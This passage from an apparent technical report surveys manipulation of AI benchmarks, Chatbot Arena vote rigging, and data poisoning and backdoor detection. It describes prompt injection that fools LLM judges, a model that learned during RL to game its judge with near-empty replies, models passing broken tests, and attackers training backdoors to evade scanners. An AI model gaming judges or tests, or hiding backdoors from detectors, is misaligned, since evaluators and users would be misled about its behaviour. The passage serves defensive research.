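OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken, while an AI-assisted review found 200. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model therefore failed only 19.7% of tasks, so by the engineers' count, at least 14.4% of all tasks were broken ones that it passed. Some of these had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix. In others, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

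### Rigged votes and selective scores

Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, ranks models by popular vote instead of an answer key. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score $r$, chosen to fit all the votes, such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 17 points, for example, means that a model should win about 52% of the time.

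In January 2025 two groups published simulated attacks based on about 1.7 million past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple classifier that counts words can break the models' anonymity, recognising a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for that model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains.

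Moving one of the top five models by one place took 163 to 903 votes in six of the eight cases reported, and 1,236 and 3,125 in the other two. Because the chosen model rarely appeared, casting those votes required starting between 10,000 and 196,000 conversations. If the site had no defences, the attack would cost about $440, mostly to build the classifier. The site did have defences, and its operators knew of no real attempts.

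An attacker can raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena even by voting in contests between other models, because the site fits all the scores together and a vote between any two models can shift a third. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this effect. With 20,000 rigged votes, the chosen model rose by about four places on average when the attacker voted only in its own contests, and by about ten when the attacker voted in every contest. It gained five or six places even if it never appeared. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a smaller and more realistic simulation, the average gain was three to five places.

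Developers can also raise their leaderboard rank without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Each score depends partly on chance, so the best of several is usually too high. A research agent that reports only its most favourable benchmark gets the same advantage.

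To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. If the versions really differed, their scores would vary more, and picking the best would gain more. The paper's own simulation is hard to use because the gain is given as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

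Arena data is also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The use of private testing was selective reporting rather than an attack, because the Arena allowed it.

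### Fooling automatic judges

Collecting human votes takes weeks, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a reference model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this benchmark with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. Replies consisting only of self-praise won less than 1% of the time. A reply that used prompt injection, imitating the layout of the judge's instructions so that the judge compared two fake, empty answers, won 76.8%. Adding an optimised string of near-gibberish raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. Zheng and colleagues developed the reply without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

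A model can learn to fool a judge without anyone intending it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge comparing its answers with correct solutions. The trained model learned to reply with little more than an opening such as "Solution", which the judge accepted. The researchers also tested ten empty replies, including a single colon, on other judges. On one dataset, the most effective reply fooled Llama 3 70B 79.7% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 4.1%. Training a judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong reduced the rate to nearly zero, but this training protects only against tricks of that kind.

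Unreliable judges also affect research on attacks, because researchers often use them to measure the attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on harmful answers with 6,642 labels checked by people and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance. Many attacks looked more successful than they were because the judges counted harmless answers as harmful. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, that language models also filter training data. Text written to get a favorable verdict from a judge might therefore also get poisoned data past a filter.

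### Remedies

A private test set keeps the questions off the web. But testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions to the developer. Developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena receive every prompt those models are given. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key.

Some benchmarks include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the test from their training data. OpenAI recommends strict use of these strings, along with password protection. A canary string works only if developers look for it and everyone who copies the questions copies the string too. A developer who wants to cheat can also use it to find the test.

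Freshly written questions cannot be in the training data of an existing model. But they are expensive to write, and Chen and colleagues point out that the existing collections of new coding tasks are small and lack variety. SWE-Bench Pro shows that a new benchmark can have as many errors as an old one. Once the questions are published and a crawler collects them, they can also end up in the training data of later models. An agent might also look up the answer during the test, so Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

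Chatbot Arena can screen votes by flagging users whose choices are unusual. Attackers can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the model they are promoting is not in the contest. The site could catch them by publishing slightly false scores, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate. When Min and colleagues discarded votes in which a strong favourite lost, their attack still raised the model six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Logins and limits on voting make an attack more expensive, but a rich attacker could hire real people to vote.

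### Poisoned validation data

Some defences against poisoned training data rely on a small set of trusted examples. Suppose the owner of the toy spam filter keeps 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages for validation, and accepts a retrained filter only if it makes fewer errors on them than the old one. With a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, the old threshold of 5 produces about 6.2 errors on average. The ten poison samples that moved the threshold to 6.36 raise the average to about 17.6 errors, mostly by letting more spam through, so the owner rejects the new filter.

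Now suppose that the attacker can also change the labels of six of the 1,000 validation messages, all spam with scores between 5 and 6.36, to "legitimate". The old filter blocks these messages, so its apparent errors rise by six to 12.2. The poisoned filter lets them through, so its apparent errors fall by six to 11.6, which is enough for the owner to accept it.

Other defences can fail in the same way. A developer might try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on trusted data, but if that data contains the trigger with the attacker's label, the training strengthens the backdoor. Trusted datasets are usually better guarded than web text, but they are small, so an attacker who gains access needs few poison samples. Careful checking does not guarantee clean data either. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% of the tasks were still faulty.

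## Tests of methods for finding and removing poison

Someone who wants to protect a model from poisoning can inspect the training data, inspect the finished model, or change how the model trains. The choice depends on what they have access to. A developer has the training data, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has only its parameters, and a customer who uses a model through its developer's servers sees only its answers. Most of the methods work well against the attacks they were designed for, but they often fail against other attacks or against an attacker who knows how they work.

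### Discarding unusual examples

The simplest defence is to discard training examples that look out of place. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage an attacker could still do. One of their filters discards any example that lies too far from the average of its class. Let $F$ be the set of examples that the filter accepts, $n$ the number of clean examples, and $\varepsilon n$ the number of poison samples. Whatever poison the attacker picks from $F$, the trained model's average loss on the clean data cannot exceed

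$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

The second term treats all the poison as if it were at the most harmful point the filter accepts. With enough data, the loss on new examples will be close to the loss on the clean training data, so the formula also bounds the harm on new examples.

Two image datasets were hard to poison in this way, but film reviews were much easier. With 3% poison, a review classifier's error rate could rise from 12% to 23%. Such a classifier has thousands of word features, many of them nearly irrelevant, which probably gives an attacker more ways to craft poison that doesn't look unusual.

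The bound assumes that the defender knows the true class averages. In practice the defender has to estimate them from data that includes the poison, which can shift the estimates, as it did in the detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed. A year later the same three researchers attacked filters of this kind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They searched for the most harmful poison that would also pass the filter, and placed the poison samples close together. A filter that looks for examples without near neighbours misses these samples because they are near one another.

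Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade filters that remove poisoned data. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate from 12% to 29% on film reviews and from 3% to 24% on spam. The same filters stopped older attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the clean data and the defence, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a spammer could expect.

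### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Poison that looks normal to a person may stand out in the internal representation of a network that has trained on it, because the network has learned to treat the trigger as important. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter. They train a network on all the data, then take the examples with one label and find the direction $v$ in which their representations vary most. (In matrix terms, $v$ is the top singular vector of the table of representations after subtracting the average.) Each example gets the score

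$$s_i = \big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is its representation and $\bar f$ the average for that label. The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and trains again. On CIFAR-10, this usually brought the backdoor's success rate down to about the error rate of a clean network.

The method works only if the poison rate is fairly high. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples are poison, and their average lies a distance $d$ from the clean average, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. To dominate $v$, this added variance must exceed roughly $\sigma^2$, the largest variance of the clean examples in any direction. At a poison rate of 5%, $d$ must be about 4.6 times $\sigma$, which is plausible for a strong trigger. For 250 documents among 260 million, $d$ must be about 1,000 times $\sigma$. Pretraining text also has no labels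 to divide it into smaller groups, though a developer could first sort it by topic.

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed in 2018, uses the same representations but splits each label's examples into two groups. In a poisoned set of speed-limit signs, one group would contain real speed-limit signs and the other stop signs with the sticker. The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender needs a further check, such as training a new model without the suspicious group and seeing whether it gives those examples a different label. Clean-label poison would pass this check, because its labels are correct.

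### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

If a model has already misbehaved, its developer can ask which training examples were responsible. A common approximation uses copies of the model saved during training. For a training example $z$ and the bad output $z'$, it adds up

$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters of copy $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. A large positive total means that training on $z$ made the bad output more likely. Gradient matching works by making this kind of product large, so tracing should rank its poison highly.

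Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, instead repeatedly clustered the training data and ruled out the clusters that did not contribute to a known error. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples their method flagged were poison, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. Either kind of tracing helps only after someone has noticed the misbehaviour, and calculating a gradient for every document in a web-sized dataset takes a great deal of computation.

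### Filtering a web-sized dataset

Suppose that a dataset contains 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 of them are poison, enough to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A filter that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly drops 0.1% of the clean text would leave two or three poison documents and discard about 260,000 clean ones. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poison documents, so two or three would almost certainly do nothing. Losing one clean document in a thousand would do the developer very little harm.

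The same filter is close to useless if people have to review every document it discards. Only about one in 1,050 of those documents is poison. At a minute each, the review would take about 4,300 hours, or two working years. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens with 250 poison documents, it would take about 80 working years, and reviewers would find one poison document in every 40,000 they read.

An attacker who knows that a filter removes 99% of poison can plant 25,000 documents instead of 250, so that about 250 still get through. Even 25,000 documents would be less than 0.01% of the dataset. The 99% is also an average over the poison that the filter's makers used to test it. If the filter is public, an attacker can rewrite a document until it passes.

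Screening can also miss harmful data that looks harmless. Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In homeopathic learning, a batch of data can be harmless on its own but become harmful when the developer mixes it with clean data.

### Trigger inversion

Someone who has only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. Bolun Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label $y$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image. The patch consists of a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $p$:

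$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The last term penalises large masks, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Getting the model to classify every image as a "4" normally takes a large patch, but a patch about the size of the trigger is enough if the attacker has planted a backdoor for "4".

Suppose the smallest patches for ten labels cover 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 68, 70 and 9 pixels. The median is 60.5, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gives 8.1. The last label's patch is 51.5 pixels below the median, which is 6.3 times this scaled distance and well over the usual threshold of 2. The ratio for every other label is at most 1.2.

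Finding a small patch does not prove that anyone planted it. Mirzaei (2025) notes in *DISTIL* that searching over pixels often produces adversarial noise, which fools the model without being a planted trigger and so causes false alarms. Clean models can also learn shortcuts. A model that has seen cows only on grass may call anything on grass a cow.

The search is much harder for language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the defender doesn't know the attacker's intended output and can't adjust text gradually, as one can a pixel's value, because text consists of separate tokens. A program that searches for the trigger and the output together tends to oscillate without converging. A tool called BAIT searches only for the output. It assumes that a backdoored model will complete the attacker's output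 without the trigger if it is given a clean prompt followed by the output's first token. This works only if the output is always the same.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models and when the defender has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion takes far more computation and was arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew.

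Detectors often failed on new kinds of model. Small changes to their settings greatly affected their performance, which suggests that the teams had tuned them to each round of the competition.

The evaluators also tested backdoors that work only some of the time. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On question-answering models from 2023, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05. On large language models from 2024, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0 when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, some of these detectors did much worse, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but unreliable triggers are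 still a threat because an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly does not need it to work every time.

Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The programme did not test any of these models, as it covered none with more than about seven billion parameters.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that avoids a blind search. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poison samples:

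1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poison samples, trigger included.
2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without the ten most suspicious strings.

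The score in the third step is

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta B(x)$$

where a low value is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $A$ measures how much attention the question's tokens give to the candidate $x$. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. $H$ is the randomness of the answer, which falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. $B$ is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate.

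The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The method found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code when the trigger was present. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings it collected or scored too poorly to reach the final ten.

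Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository were poisoned, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every poisoned model found.

The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. A model might memorise a few hundred poison documents from pretraining much more weakly. The search requires no knowledge of the backdoor, but the final comparison used separate tests for the two behaviours, repeated sentences and security flaws. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner requires the model's parameters, works best on fixed outputs and should be one defence among several.

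### ToxScreen and the token look-up

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, call harmful prompts safe, write negatively, or criticise a particular person. The defender had the model's parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, but did not know the trigger.

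Gradient-based search, which repeatedly changes tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely, never recovered a planted trigger. It found generic jailbreaks instead, because these also produce the bad behaviour and nothing in the search method favoured the trigger over them.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a token look-up. They added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some backdoors barely worked, so there was little to find. In other cases, almost any added token made the model misbehave. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's high rank was uninformative.

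This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger on a list, but the researchers had put it on the list. A real defender could test every token in a vocabulary of 150,000, but there are 22.5 billion possible two-token triggers, and testing each with 150 prompts would require more than three trillion answers. Testing tokens would also miss the backdoor that made the model criticise a particular person, because any discussion of that person, rather than a specific token, activated it.

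To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each token disconnects the model's refusals from the parameters that normally produce them. Filtering by this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. An earlier version of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues' *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reported that a scan based on this idea recovered 42% of triggers.

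They also argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, so a search for any such change will produce a great many false alarms. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to avoid this problem by training a second model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it should differ most from the suspect on prompts close to the trigger. Ranking topics by this difference placed the relevant ones far higher than chance would. But the researchers had deliberately included some topics close to the triggers among the 518 they tested, and a real defender might not have any such topics to test. The researchers also found only weak signs of memorisation in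 a backdoored model of their own. Microsoft's scanner relies on such signs, so it would have little to detect in that model.

### Poison without a trigger

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) poisoned models to produce the attacker's chosen name or sentence across a whole task, such as writing short verses. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 18 such models. It extracted fragments of the attacker's text from all 18, but the models had no trigger for it to reconstruct, and they scored no higher than clean ones. The scanner also detected only two of four models that did have a trigger.

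One method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then generates 90 answers for each task and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models based on Llama and 61 of 108 based on Qwen, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the misses were weak attacks. Among the 53 Llama models in which the attacker's text appeared in at least 60% of answers, it identified 45. This higher rate is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to detect one.

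The method depends on the poisoned task being on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The method also did worse when the clean fine-tuning data covered more tasks, because each of these also changes the model. It identified the poisoned task in eight of 12 models with 20 clean tasks, but in at most two with 40 or 100, unless it examined ten tasks instead of three.

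### Reading a trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model may be risky if it controls other software. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running it. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let $x_k$ be the form in which token $k$ normally reaches that matrix. The method calculates

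$$z(k) = \frac{\|\Delta W x_k\| - \mu(k)}{\sigma(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $\sigma(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of $\|\Delta W x_k\|$ among clean fine-tuned models. A high $z$ means that fine-tuning changed the model's treatment of that token unusually strongly. The comparison with clean models is essential, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and two unrelated clean models gave very similar raw rankings.

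On a simple question-answering task, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models (under 400 million parameters). TrojAI's experience with weight analysis is a reason to doubt that the method will work as well on large models.

### Rewriting the data

A developer who cannot find the poison can try to make it harmless. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training. In their preferred version, the rewriter is also given similar examples from a trusted dataset. They compared it with CROW, which changes the training procedure, and CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the finished model is answering. The success rates in the table are averages over five backdoors and four models. The times are for one attack on one model and cover rewriting, training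 and answering the test prompts.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |

A backdoor that still works 31% of the time is a serious fault, and an attacker could try again. The poison was also easy for the rewriter to recognize because it contained openly harmful answers. The rewriter would be less likely to change a plausible false claim, and most of the false claims in the tests on web comments survived rewriting.

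### Repairing a poisoned model

Further training on clean data can remove a backdoor if it trains the model to do the opposite, as it did with Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor. Unrelated clean data may leave the backdoor intact, as in Hu and colleagues' agents. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot tell which case applies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training removes backdoors better. This method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist. The developer does not need to know the trigger to use it.

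*Fine-Pruning* combined training on clean data with the removal of neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be using them. In some tests on small networks, this cut the attack success rate to zero with little loss of accuracy. Pruning has worked less well on language models. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general-knowledge test. With backdoors that trigger negative writing, some forms of pruning increased the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81% when the researchers removed 90% of the parts being pruned, and the models' knowledge scores fell to chance.

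Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean. Retraining without the poison is more reliable, provided the developer has found it.

### When the attacker adapts

Most of these tests used attackers who took no account of the defence. Attackers can sometimes adapt to a defence by controlling only the data, as in Koh and colleagues' attacks on filters. Against *Localize-and-Detect*, an attacker can refer to the same thing by several names so that no single string appears often enough to be detected. In 12 attacks that did this, the poison became less effective. Only two succeeded, and the method still caught both. But another attack, which rotated through five names, stayed effective and escaped detection.

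An attacker who controls the training has more ways to evade detection. Khilar added the detector's score for the trigger to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping that score low. Detection fell from two of two models to none, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it, though an attacker could adapt to that too. In another test, the attacker left the early layers untrained, then filled them with random changes of a normal size in eight models and with changes copied from a clean fine-tuned model in eight others. The detector failed on all 16, though the copied changes also destroyed four of the backdoors.

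Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it or make the model less capable. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their internal activity on clean prompts close to the original model's. Backdoors for negative writing mostly survived, but the average success rate of those against refusals fell from 39% without the disguise to about 9% with it. The largest models tested, with 8 billion parameters, lost about half of their general ability on some benchmarks. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise found that an attacker could not hide from their method without weakening the backdoor, though they tried only one kind of evasion.

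How useful a scanner is therefore depends on who the attacker is. Someone who uploads a finished model can test it against every public scanner first and keep training until it passes. No scanner can offer a general guarantee against this attacker, because undetectable backdoors are possible in at least some networks. An outsider who posts web pages cannot add a penalty to the developer's loss function or check the result before release, so a scanner that a trainer could evade may still hinder them.

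## Records of where data came from

Filters and scanners look for poison in the data or for its effects in the model. A developer can also keep provenance records of where each piece of data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. A good record is harder for an attacker to defeat than a filter, but it covers only the data's history.

Suppose a contractor writes 5,000 example answers, poisons 100 of them and signs the file. The signature shows that the file came from someone with the contractor's key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the answers are poisoned. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, makes the same point about signed media. A picture's signed record gives context for judging whether the picture is authentic,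 but it cannot show that the picture is true.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common version, SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Recorded hashes are well suited to image datasets that list web addresses. Suppose one row gives the address of a picture on a gardening site, the caption "a red tulip" and the picture's hash, which begins 7c1e. The site's owner lets the domain lapse, and a new owner puts a different picture at the old address. A developer who downloads the new picture computes a hash beginning b402 and discards the picture because the hashes don't match. This check defeats the expired-domain attack for every picture that the compilers hashed before the domain changed owners.

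NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recommends this procedure in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Only the publisher and the downloader have to cooperate, and the hashes for 400 million images take up just 12.8 gigabytes. The main drawback is false alarms, because a site that resizes or recompresses its pictures changes their hashes too. Carlini and colleagues' search of LAION-400M suggests that most changed pictures are harmless, so a strict check would needlessly discard many of them. That may be one reason only some datasets have adopted hashes.

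Hashes also don't detect poison that was already there when the compilers first collected the data. If a Wikipedia snapshot contained vandalism when they hashed it, an unaltered copy will still match the hash.

### Signed manifests and hash trees

An attacker who can edit the list of hashes can replace both a picture and its hash. To prevent this, the publisher lists every file and its hash in a manifest and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

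A hash tree saves the downloader from needing the whole manifest. The publisher joins the files' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here $\|$ means joining two hashes end to end. The publisher signs only the root. To check one picture among 400 million, a downloader needs 29 other hashes, one for each level of the tree, which total less than a kilobyte.

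The NSA guidance applies signatures to a developer's own data as well. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version, and an append-only log should record every change. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. An insider could still add poisoned data, but the log would show whose key signed the change. Staff have to protect their keys, and the log is awkward when old material has to be deleted.

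### Dataset documentation

A hash is not much use to someone who does not know how the publisher collected the data. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a "datasheet" describing its sources, collection methods and intended uses. Model cards do a similar job for models. Both need only the publisher's cooperation and some hours of work, but readers cannot check their contents the way they can check a hash. Many publishers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model repository Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

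In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the documentation of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, by tracing them back to their sources. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and the error rate was above 50%. The audit was about copyright rather than poisoning, but a licence is among the easier facts to record, so the same pages are probably no more reliable about who had edited the data.

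### Content credentials

Content credentials attach a signed history to a photograph, video or other file. The standard comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera signs the picture's hash together with details such as the time, and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the hashes no longer match.

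This works only if camera makers, software companies and websites all take part. Several camera makers and AI image generators now attach credentials, but many websites strip them when a user uploads a file. An attacker can always remove them too, so a missing credential means very little.

A valid credential can mislead too. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not taken. Even without such a fault, an artist could sign a picture altered with Nightshade. The credentials would correctly name the artist as its source, but the picture would still be poisoned training data for an image generator.

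### Attestations for datasets and models

Software companies have a similar problem, because a modern program contains thousands of components that other people wrote. One solution is an attestation, a signed statement from the system that built the program. It lists the hashes of the inputs, the steps the system ran and the hash of the result. A framework called SLSA grades how hard these statements are to forge.

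A developer could build the same kind of chain for a model, from the raw crawl through the filtered text to the finished parameters. If the input to one step does not match the output of the previous step, somebody has swapped or altered a file in between. Building the chain takes little computation, but every tool in it has to produce attestations, and the chain begins only at the first attestation, which for web text is usually made at the crawl.

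Adoption has begun with finished models, the last step in the chain. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing all of a model's files together, and the chipmaker Nvidia signs the models in its public catalogue. Signing protects customers from tampered copies but not from the trainer, who can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. NIST therefore recommends provenance records for models but also advises treating any model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its outputs could do.

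The NSA guidance suggests that customers ask for formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certification a lot, since a supplier who had never checked the data could sign it truthfully.

### Proof-of-training-data

Attestations from a developer's own computers will not convince someone who distrusts the developer. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asked how a developer could show an outsider, such as a regulator, that a model was trained on the stated data. In their protocol, which they call proof-of-training-data, the developer hands over the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Repeating the training run would take the outsider as much computation as the original, so they propose checks that need less.

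One check ties the training run to the data in advance. The developer has to compute the random seed for training from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(d_n)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the training examples and $r$ is a short random number the developer picks. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in one document changes the whole order, so a developer cannot train on one dataset and later construct another that would be consistent with the same checkpoints.

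Another check uses memorisation. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it better than comparable text that it has not seen, and this advantage then fades. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint with parameters $W$, the advantage is

$$M(d, W) = \bar{\ell}_{\text{unseen}}(W) - \ell(d; W)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average loss on unseen text. If the developer is telling the truth, $M$ should jump at the checkpoint that follows the document's turn in the order. The outsider needs to test only about 1% of the documents. Together, these two checks cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. The outsider can also retrain a few segments between checkpoints and compare the results, which costs more and requires suitable hardware.

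Choi and colleagues tested the checks mainly on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. When they joined the records of two different training runs, the parameters jumped at the join, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the text before that point. The memorisation check was also good at detecting when training had skipped some of the stated data, even just 5% of a segment.

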